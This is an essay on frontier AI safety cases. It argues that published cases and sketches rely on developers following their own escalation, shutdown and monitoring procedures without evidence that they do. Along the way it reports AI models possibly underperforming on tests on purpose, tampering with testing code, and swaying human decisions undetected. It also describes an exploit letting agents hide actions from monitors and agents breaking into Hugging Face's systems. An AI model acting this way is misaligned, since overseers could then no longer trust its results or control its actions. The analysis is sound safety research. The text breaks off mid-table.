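# The assumption that AI developers follow their own procedures in frontier safety cases

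## Safety cases and the developer's place in them

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, for treating a particular system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Organizations that run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually ahead of a large decision such as opening a plant, and a regulator or another reviewer examines the reasoning before anyone acts on it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had mostly prescribed how to do things. Under the new approach, they set a safety goal and the operator had to show how it would meet it.

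In a safety case, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to run the system. Reviewers start by assuming it is unsafe, and test reports do not change that unless someone explains why they show the system is safe. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they reduce accidents.

Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. An AI system's safety, like an aircraft's, depends partly on how it is built and partly on what people do around it every day. Whoever writes a safety case can argue that those people will do their part, or can assume it. This choice matters a good deal, and it is easy to miss in a document that is mostly about the AI system.

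### Claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters

A claim is a statement that a safety case's author argues for. The top-level claim is that the system is safe enough, and the author breaks it into sub-claims narrow enough to settle with evidence such as test results, training records and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from what we know or assume to the claim. An assumption is something the author takes as given rather than argues for.

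The regulator of British military flying offers a worked example in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Shortened and reworded, one branch of it looks like this:

- Top-level claim: the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment.
  - Sub-claim: the aircraft is safe to operate.
  - Sub-claim: its operators are operating it safely.
    - Sub-claim: the flying orders comply with regulations and deal with the hazards.
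      - Assumption: the hazard analysis has found every credible hazard.
      - Evidence: formal endorsement of the orders, periodic reviews, audits.
    - Sub-claim: crews follow the orders on every flight.
      - Evidence: active supervision, and checks by a unit that evaluates standards.
    - Sub-claim: the crews are competent.
      - Evidence: training records, logbooks, periodic assessments.

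Each line gives a reason to believe the line above it. The second level separates the condition of the aircraft from the conduct of its crew, since an airworthy aircraft can still be unsafe if the crew ignores the height limit. The author therefore has to show both that the orders are good and that crews follow them, so the tree includes "crews follow the orders" as a separate claim with its own evidence. The Authority adds that evidence should include "verbs as well as nouns". A logbook supports the claim about crew competence only if supervisors check it every month, so the case has to include those checks as well as the logbook.

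A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt the step from evidence to claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. In the example, radar records showing crews flying below the limit would be a rebutting defeater, because they give reason to think the claim false. If supervisors announced their inspection flights a week ahead, that would be an undercutting defeater. The inspections would no longer show how crews fly on other days, so they would not support the claim, though it could still be true.

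*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim with an open defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until the case's authors either refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Authors are not naturally inclined to look for defeaters, since their job is to build a case in the system's favour. To address this, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, includes a documented search for defeaters and a "countercase", an argument for the opposite of the top-level claim.

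### Safety cases and sketches for frontier AI

Most of the frontier AI safety cases that the public can read are sketches, which are outlines or worked examples with some or all of the evidence hypothetical or missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes several written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Complete cases are much harder to find. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company building a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently make these available. The paper's own trial used a potential model safety case, covering one risk, that Google DeepMind had provided in 2025.

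A safety case sketch is meant to show what the argument would look like, so a lack of evidence is not a defect. A reader can still learn from it which statements its authors thought needed support and which they were content to assume.

Two types of argument dominate. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability, for example that it could not help a novice build a biological weapon even if both tried. The developer supports this mainly with capability tests, along with a justification of where the threshold for dangerous capability lies. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may have the ability but claims that safeguards contain it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list two further types, that the model reliably refrains from harm and that other AI systems have verified its safety. They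 expected early cases to rest on inability arguments, and expected those arguments to stop working once models crossed the thresholds.

As developers move from inability arguments to control arguments, the two main types, their safety cases depend more on the conduct of their own staff. An inability argument requires staff to run the tests properly and to run them again when the model changes. Buhl and colleagues include this second requirement in their illustration, where the case allows for a margin of expected improvement in the model and the developer must prepare a new case once the model uses up that margin. A control argument requires much more of staff, who have to keep the safeguards running for as long as the model is in use and make any decisions that the safeguards leave to humans.

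A safety case is also different from a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy in which a developer commits in advance to which capabilities will trigger which safeguards and who will decide. The framework covers all of the developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues see the two as complementary. A developer can use a safety case to document that it followed its framework for a particular model, but it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

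### Product, process and organizational assurance

A laboratory burns a sample of an office fire door and finds that it holds back fire for the required half hour. This is product assurance, or evidence about the thing itself. The manufacturer can show that it built the door to the tested design, and the installer can show that it fitted the right hinges and seals. This is process assurance, or evidence about how people built and tested the thing. Neither kind of evidence covers what the office staff do afterwards, such as propping the door open all summer.

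Every certificate is still accurate, but the door will not stop a fire. The owner lacks organizational assurance, which is evidence about the organization that runs the system, such as whether anyone walks the corridor, whether staff know why the door matters, and whether the manager removes the extinguisher or steps around it.

For an AI model, product assurance includes the results of capability tests and the rate at which a filter blocks harmful requests. Process assurance covers how the developer trained the model and who checked the tests. Organizational assurance covers the people who read the alerts and can switch the model off. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance for equipment projects, generally rates arguments from explicit product evidence as more credible than arguments from development processes. That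 ranking is sensible for judging whether the door resists fire, but it does not help with the extinguisher, which no further test of the door will reveal.

### The organizational premise

The organizational premise is that the developer is competent to carry out its safety procedures and will do so. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

Competence is whether the developer's staff have the training, tools, authority and time to carry out a safety procedure. Adherence is whether staff and managers actually follow the written procedure, and on time, even when doing so conflicts with the company's other interests. A company might have a team that can withdraw a model within an hour, but an executive who tells the team to wait until after the product launch. Another might have reviewers who open every alert as required but do not know enough biology to recognise a dangerous one.

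Competence and adherence also require different evidence. Training records and drills can show competence, but they are much weaker evidence of adherence, because the company gives up almost nothing by following a procedure in a drill. Occasions when following the procedure meant delaying a release or overruling somebody senior are more informative, but a developer may have had few of them. At a minimum, the Ministry of Defence asks for evidence that staff in key roles had the appropriate competencies and that the project implemented its safety management system as defined. A safety management system is an organization's formal arrangements for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, checking performance and correcting faults.

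Good conduct can involve departing from a procedure. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care wards where the written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, the doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription afterwards, and the patient may be better off for it. A safety case based on the written procedure would still misdescribe how the ward works. Departures from procedure can be sound or dangerous, but either kind makes the safety case inaccurate until somebody revises the procedure or the case.

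For an AI developer, the premise has four parts. The table uses invented examples to show how each part can fail in either way.

| Part | What the developer's people have to do | A failure of competence | A failure of adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Pass a warning to someone with the authority to stop the work | The tester does not know whom to call | A manager holds the report back until after the launch |
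| Incident response | Contain a problem within the time the argument allows | The engineer on duty has never practised a shutdown | The team delays the shutdown to spare large customers |
| Access control | Limit the model to the people and uses in the case, and keep its safeguards as described | Nobody has a full list of who holds access | A team shares one login to save time |
| Vigilance | Go on checking carefully through long quiet periods and under commercial pressure | Reviewers receive more alerts than they can read | Reviewers clear alerts unread to meet a target |

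### How an assumption enters a safety case

Buhl and colleagues' illustration includes a common safeguard in which an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to staff. Suppose a developer wants to claim that this safeguard prevents large-scale misuse, but it works only if staff act on each flag within 24 hours. That condition can enter the safety case in three ways.

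The developer can declare the assumption in a line such as "Assumption: staff act on every flag within 24 hours." The standard notations for drawing safety cases have a symbol for this. In the OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a technical standard for such diagrams, an "assumed" claim is one the author declares without evidence or argument, and claims that still need support have a separate mark. The research institute fortiss, in its formal version of another notation, defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. Declaring an assumption is respectable practice. Reviewers can see it, and the author may justify it elsewhere in the case, as the Military Aviation Authority expects for the hazard assumption in its example. ASEMS adds that where evidence cannot replace an assumption, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree it.

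A claim can also include the condition, as in "Provided that staff act on flags within 24 hours, monitoring prevents large-scale misuse." The developer can prove this claim without showing that staff act on flags, but a reader who wants to know whether the system is safe also needs to know whether they do. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that monitoring prevents large-scale misuse if staff act in time, 80% confident that they will, and 50% confident that it does so even if they don't. Overall confidence is then 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20, or about 89%. Raising confidence in the monitoring from 99% to 100% adds less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the staff from 80% to 90% adds about five. These numbers are made up, but the pattern holds whenever the technical evidence is already strong and the evidence about the organization is not.

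Finally, the condition may not appear in the safety case at all. The claim is "monitoring prevents large-scale misuse", and the evidence is that the monitor flagged 95% of the misuse attempts that testers planted. A person has to act on a flag to prevent the misuse, but the case never mentions that person. A reviewer finds the gap only by asking what has to happen after an attempt is flagged. If nobody reads flags at weekends, the reviewer has an undercutting defeater, because the test result is correct but no longer supports the top-level claim. The reviewer can record this in the format from *Defeater Cards* (2026), which has a field for the assumption behind each defeater, so that later reviewers know to look again if circumstances change.

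In all three versions, the developer could have written the sentence about the staff as a claim and supported it with evidence, such as response times from the past year, including weekends.

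## Where the published sketches rely on the developer following its own procedures

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical company and includes two claims about the company's own conduct. The company sells access to an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so it cannot use an inability argument. It relies instead on safeguards: it trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, uses classifiers to block harmful requests and answers, bans accounts, and pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards).

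To measure the safeguards, the company pays a red team to attack them and records how long each member needs to get harmful requests answered. It then uses those times in a risk model. Expected harm per year is *aD*∫*p*(*t*)*f*(*t*)d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards reduce risk by slowing attempts. If a novice can make *Q* useful requests a day, an attempt that needs *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion. The quantities in the model all describe the novices, the assistant or the safeguards, not the company.

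The company comes in only with the safety case built on top of the model. Shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

- C0: The assistant does not raise risk above a set threshold.
  - C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one known pathway.
  - C2: If the safeguards stay in place and staff follow the company's policies, risk along that pathway stays below the threshold.
    - C2.1: The company will correct the deployment within one month of finding risk above the threshold.
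    - C2.2: The tests give a cautious estimate of risk one month ahead.
    - C2.3: That estimate is currently below the threshold.
  - C3: The company will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as it offers the assistant.

### A policy as evidence for itself

The only evidence given for C2.1 is "See procedural policies (section 2.6)". That section sets out three policies. The company tests the assistant before release and does not release it if the estimated risk is too high. It keeps testing throughout the deployment. It corrects a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The evidence that the company will make this correction is therefore its own policy of doing so, which falls short of the Military Aviation Authority's standard because it names a procedure without showing that the company follows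 it.

C3 has the same pointer and adds only that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That covers intruders, but employees are best placed to switch off a classifier, and they might do so because it annoys paying customers. The three policies don't include a promise to leave the safeguards alone either. They protect the safeguards only indirectly. If somebody removed one, the continuing tests should show a higher risk and the one-month policy would apply, provided staff were still testing the safeguards actually in use.

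C3 also covers a long period. Feakins and colleagues write that safety cases in established industries run from the start of development to decommissioning. A policy written before release can't show what staff were doing a year later.

C2.1 can be read more charitably, because it sits under C2, which is a conditional claim. If the reader grants that staff follow the policies, C2.1 needs only the support of a policy of correcting deployments within a month. But C0 is unconditional, so the company still has to show that C2's condition holds. C3 covers the part of that condition about safeguards, but no separate claim covers the part about policies. Those policies include continued testing, without which the company would not know that it had anything to correct. On either reading, the argument relies on the company's word that it will follow its policies.

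The appendices on patching, safeguards, possible adjustments and the red team add no support for either claim. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers hold drills before release to practise responding to emerging risks. Such drills would be evidence, mostly of competence, but the paper does not list them under C2.1 or C3.

They argue much more carefully that the red team will do its job. They worry that red-teamers who work for the company or hold shares in it might go easy on the safeguards to avoid interfering with a release, and that others might get bored. The company in their sketch therefore hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for succeeding, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure they have no stake in the product. They give five lines of evidence for this one sub-claim. The same worries apply at least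 as strongly to a manager who would have to restrict access to a product already on sale, and who probably does hold shares.

### The arithmetic of a conditional claim

A conditional claim such as C2 can be true while the system is much more dangerous than the claim suggests. Let F stand for "staff follow the procedures". Then:

P(harm) = P(harm | F) × P(F) + P(harm | not F) × P(not F)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of serious harm is 0.001 if staff follow the procedures and 0.2 if they don't, and that they follow them with probability 0.95. The overall chance of serious harm is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the chance when staff follow the procedures. More than nine-tenths of the overall chance comes from cases where they don't.

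As in the earlier example of flagged misuse, better safeguards help much less than more reliable staff. Making the safeguards ten times better cuts the total by only about 8%, while raising the chance that staff follow the procedures from 95% to 99% cuts it by almost three-quarters. To keep the total within twice the original conditional figure, that chance would have to be about 99.5%, which is a lot to expect from a written policy.

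The result depends heavily on the 0.2 chance of harm after a lapse. If a lapse raised the chance only to 0.002, the total would be 0.00105 and lapses would hardly matter. A developer can therefore strengthen its case by showing that staff follow the procedures or that lapses barely raise the chance of harm.

Clymer and colleagues already have a tool for estimating the second term in the formula. They simulate what happens if a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, risk climbs, crosses the threshold after three months and eventually levels off at a higher rate. They use the three months to justify the one-month promise. The higher rate is also an estimate of the risk if the company never responds, which is close to the second term, but they don't use it that way.

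A developer would also have to be careful about the source of its estimate of P(harm | not F). Companies are probably most likely to miss a deadline when the fix is difficult and the product is selling well. A jailbreak can do more damage at those times, so an estimate based on ordinary lapses would be too low.

### Promises about alarms and training

In 2024, Anthropic published three safety case sketches for models at "ASL-4", a level in its frontier safety framework that it had not yet defined. They are written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, with the caveat that "Nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan." They are useful as a record of what an AI company thought such a case would contain. The second sketch is about controlling a model that may be working against its developer, which is a separate subject. The first and third rely on the developer in less obvious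 ways.

In the first sketch, the developer monitors the model during use for features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with deception or harmful plans. If a feature of high concern activates, the session ends automatically. People have to carry out the remaining steps. Researchers study the session, where user agreements allow it, to find out why the feature activated. If such features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If the model was attempting something extremely harmful, the developer also stops using closely related models and tells the public.

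The sketch's main claim is that the model could not sabotage the organization without triggering the monitoring "and a detailed analysis of the session". The evidence is all about detection. The developer tests its method on deliberately misaligned models and runs games in which one team builds a treacherous model and another tries to catch it. If alarms went off and nobody analysed them, the claim would be false even though all of these results would still be valid.

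The developer would also have defensible reasons to ignore an alarm. By the sketch's own account, a feature for harmful intent may activate when the model is only writing about Voldemort. A team under pressure to keep a popular model running could attribute the first few alarms to fiction, and the phrase "more than a handful" is vague enough to allow this.

The developer in the sketches also promises not to train the model against any measurement that the safety case needs, unless the case is designed around such training. Otherwise, training might teach the model to evade the measurement without removing what it was meant to detect. The first sketch states flatly that the developer never used the features in training. The author admits that this promise could rule out useful training, and suggests that a weaker version might be enough. Staff who run training could also break the promise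 by accident if they did not know which measurements the safety case used.

The third sketch argues that a common type of fine-tuning does not reward deception, so the developer can trust a model trained that way to monitor other models. It states three background assumptions, which it calls plausible but not watertight. All three are about the model, for example that it was not already deceptive before fine-tuning. But the argument covers only the training that the developer analysed. The conclusion would no longer apply if another team fine-tuned the model further before using it as a monitor, and none of the three assumptions rules out such fine-tuning.

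### Inability and alignment arguments

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an inability argument can depend heavily on what staff do after release. The template argues that a model cannot give attackers enough help to create an unacceptable cyber risk, and most of it concerns tests of the model's hacking skills. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which testers can try the model on, and novel ones, which nobody can write a test for because nobody has thought of them yet. For novel attacks, the template relies on what the developer does after release.

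This branch needs three kinds of evidence. First, the developer must show that it adequately monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape. The authors suggest specific activities for this, such as working with specialist outside organizations and joining platforms where companies share information about threats. Second, the developer must show that it will revise the safety case when new risks appear, and third, that it will respond effectively if a major risk emerges quickly. For the second and third, the authors cite a revision protocol and an emergency protocol, which describes how to take the model offline promptly. Both protocols describe what the developer would do, and, as with the one-month promise, that description is offered as evidence that the developer will do it.

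Goemans and colleagues record a defeater: developers have strong incentives against extreme responses such as shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. This defeater concerns the developer's conduct, although the argument is supposed to be about the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues don't answer it, but they say that a comprehensive safety case should set out how to. Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, this open defeater is enough to stop the template from reaching its conclusion.

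The template has better support for the developer's conduct as a tester. It raises the concern that commercial pressure to release a model might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and it suggests outside validation. To show that testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, it proposes independent review of the test records and audits of the company's quality management. An auditor could also examine whether the company is ready to use its emergency protocol, but the template doesn't propose that.

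*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will be honest enough not to sabotage the work. The company trains the agent through debates, in which one AI system challenges another's answers and a judge decides who is right. The agent then works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The agent will still make some errors, so the argument also requires a "low-stakes" setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

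Whether a setting counts as low-stakes depends partly on the company. A setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small relative to everything at stake, where *ρ* is the largest loss a single decision can cause and *k* is the delay before the company retrains the system on its recent behaviour. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system over *T* steps is at most of order *ρk*√*T*. If staff let the delay double, the bound doubles too. According to the sketch, the evidence should show that the company has set up this retraining correctly, including how often it happens and how updates reach several copies of the model. That evidence would not show that staff would keep to the schedule later if computing power ran short.

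In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues are more open about the datacentre. They argue that the setting is low-stakes "assuming sufficient security in the environment implementation", so a reviewer can see that somebody has to provide that security. They also leave some technical evidence boxes blank where they have no good evidence. A second copy of the system, which answers staff questions directly, needs a separate argument. For that copy they list two risks, both of which concern staff vigilance. The system may persuade researchers to give it more freedom, or researchers may come to rely on it too much and do worse work as a result.

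### DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues published Google DeepMind's safety case for an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the argument in two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use, and the stealth of a top human. Second, tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

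The top-human standard comes from a premise about companies: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would have to be just as skilled to succeed.

The passing score on a capability test therefore depends on the organizational premise. If the company supervised the model more loosely than it supervises its employees, a less stealthy model could do the same damage, and a low stealth score would no longer be reassuring. The reviewers noticed on a first reading that a model needs no stealth if there is no effective monitoring. They also noted some confusion over whether this was an inability argument, because the discussion of human oversight made it look like a control argument.

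DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the premise. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They called this an intuitive analogy.

### How each sketch supports its reliance on the developer

The table sorts these instances of reliance into four types. Most evidence in a sketch is hypothetical, so "argued with evidence" means that the sketch includes something, beyond the written procedure, that would help to show what the developer's people do. A condition inside a claim counts as a declared assumption.

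| Source | What the developer's people have to do | Type | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Run a skilled and motivated red team | Argued with evidence | Hiring criteria, bonuses, no stake in the company |
| Clymer and colleagues | Correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Claimed without evidence | The policy that says so |
| Clymer and colleagues | Keep the safeguards in place | Claimed without evidence | The same policies, and a remark about outsiders |
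| Clymer and colleagues | Keep testing throughout the deployment | Declared as an assumption | None; it is part of the "if" in C2 |
| Anthropic, first sketch | Study flagged sessions | Claimed without evidence | Tests of detection only |
| Anthropic, first sketch | Withdraw the model after repeated alarms | Claimed without evidence | A statement of intent |
| Anthropic, first sketch | Keep the monitored features out of training | Claimed without evidence | A statement that the developer did so |
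| Anthropic, third sketch | Not train the approved monitor any further | Unstated | None |
| Goemans and colleagues | Bring out the model's full abilities in tests | Argued with evidence | Independent review, governance audits |
| Goemans and colleagues | Watch for novel attacks | Argued with evidence | Outside specialists, threat-sharing platforms |
| Goemans and colleagues | Revise the safety case when threats change | Claimed without evidence | A revision protocol |
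| Goemans and colleagues | Take the model offline in an emergency | Claimed without evidence | An emergency protocol, with an unanswered defeater |
| Buhl and colleagues, debate sketch | Retrain the system on schedule | Claimed without evidence | A requirement to show correct set-up |
| Buhl and colleagues, debate sketch | Keep the agent's environment secure | Declared as an assumption | Named as an assumption |
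| DeepMind's case, as Barrett and colleagues read it | Supervise the model at least as well as employees | Claimed without evidence | An analogy with human staff |

Some of these judgements are debatable. A reader could count an emergency protocol as weak evidence, since a company that has written one is more likely to use it than a company that hasn't. The pattern would still hold. The three places where the sketches give evidence that the developer will follow its procedures all concern testing or monitoring. Where the developer has to withdraw a model, restrict access or take it offline, which would cost it money, the sketches offer at most a written procedure or a statement of intent.

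### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The external review tests how much this gap matters to someone deciding whether to trust a safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

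The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another, then used the Assurance 2.0 method to examine its logic, evidence and possible routes to harm. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias. They also built three countercases. In one, they challenged the capability tests, arguing among other things that the model might have underperformed on purpose. The other two concern the organization.

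The reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. They did not know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis and no description of exactly which system the case covered. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research, though they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Anything they report as missing is therefore missing from the published argument, and DeepMind may well have it internally.

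They also praise the case's clear top-level claim, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to make those tests public. They call the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses, and they think its gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

#### Human oversight

According to Countercase 2, the published case relies on human oversight without justifying it. The case refers to "default oversight" but doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene or who can shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also weak, because a model can work faster than a person, at greater scale and in many identical copies that share the same faults, and may produce more than anyone can read. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. In DeepMind's own tests, current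 models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

DeepMind had listed several of these problems itself, including the possibility that economic incentives would lead a developer to supervise its models less closely. The reviewers complain that it left them unresolved.

They also offer historical counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without needing to hide it, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

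These examples are good evidence against the premise as worded, but weaker evidence against what DeepMind probably meant. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's paragraph is about people who set out to sabotage a company, and a saboteur, unlike an honest engineer, has to worry about getting caught beforehand. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion or at least 100 deaths), though the CrowdStrike case easily exceeds it. Still, both cases show that a single change can pass through ordinary oversight and do enormous damage within hours. A model that writes and deploys code would have the same opportunity to cause damage, whether by scheming or by mistake.

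One remedy the reviewers suggest is to limit the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, and to treat the case as void if that oversight is not in place. This would make the claim easier to defend, but it would also turn the premise into a condition that somebody would still have to check.

#### Product assurance alone

Countercase 3 makes a broader argument, that no developer can justify deploying a system capable of severe harm through product assurance alone. Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which a safety case based only on test results can fail, and hold that any one of them is enough:

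- **Configuration management.** The developer tests one version of the model and then deploys a slightly different one. Without controls on changes and repeated testing, the results no longer apply. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike here too, as a company whose earlier product had passed validation.
- **Integrity of the tests.** The testing software may be faulty, or a model used inside the company may have tampered with it, since that software is code the model might be able to reach.
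- **Safety governance.** Test results give no assurance that the company will maintain its oversight, respond to new threats or resist pressure to weaken its controls. For that, the reviewers want defined routes for raising concerns and people with the authority to veto a decision.
- **Safety culture and competency.** The people who run the tests and maintain the case may lack the necessary skill, or may work somewhere that discourages them from reporting mistakes.

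The third and fourth restate the organizational premise. The first two could also depend on staff conduct, because change controls and independent checks work only if people carry them out. The reviewers support the countercase mainly by citing established practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and medical devices, where they say product testing is never enough on its own. They don't show that governance or culture at DeepMind is poor, and they didn't have the access to do so. They argue that the published case would read the same even if governance or culture there were poor.

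## Escalation from a warning to a decision to stop

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted defined routes for raising concerns and people with the authority to veto a decision. Such a route has five steps: a worrying result appears, someone recognizes it as worrying, that person reports it, the report reaches someone with authority, and that person stops or changes the work.

If each of the five steps from a warning to a decision to stop worked 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, the whole route would work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Each step would have to work 99% of the time for the route to work 95% of the time. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because an approaching launch puts pressure on the tester, the manager and the executive. If the steps tend to fail together, the route fails less often than this calculation suggests,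 but its failures cluster just before releases, when a safety case depends on it most.

### Noticing a problem and reporting it

A developer can escalate a warning only after finding it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organization METR, reports that nine of the twelve frontier safety frameworks it compared specify when or how often the developer will test its models. Scheduled tests can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

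Monitoring also has gaps. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

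Someone has to decide whether a test result crosses a threshold, and this is often a matter of judgement. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, which a model crosses if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In early August 2026, tests of an unreleased model called Astra were inconclusive. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it treated that doubt as enough reason to act.

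In February 2026, Anthropic faced a similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but determined that it had not. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had earlier promised to do for models well beyond Opus 4.5.

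The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report possible non-compliance anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. The May 2025 version provided for anonymous reports to the officer. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations.

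These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. If a tester thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the policy, the formal route is internal feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is slow for an urgent warning because the reports come out every three to six months. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the channels work, because Anthropic promises to tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk but says only that it "may" tell the public.

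### Who can stop the work

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but the policy has no procedure for disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, but the reviewers cannot block anything.

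At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and can recommend a delay. The company's leadership makes the final decision, as AiNews reported when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025.

METR's December 2025 comparison found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both. All twelve had some terms on accountability.

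OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a shorter route that the company introduced for urgent warnings. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule is good because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the process "is immediately halted", but OpenAI's wording describes what staff should do, so a safety case that relied on the rule would have to show that staff follow it.

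### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times between July and October 2026. In the July incident in the table, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| Warning | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | One workload at a time |
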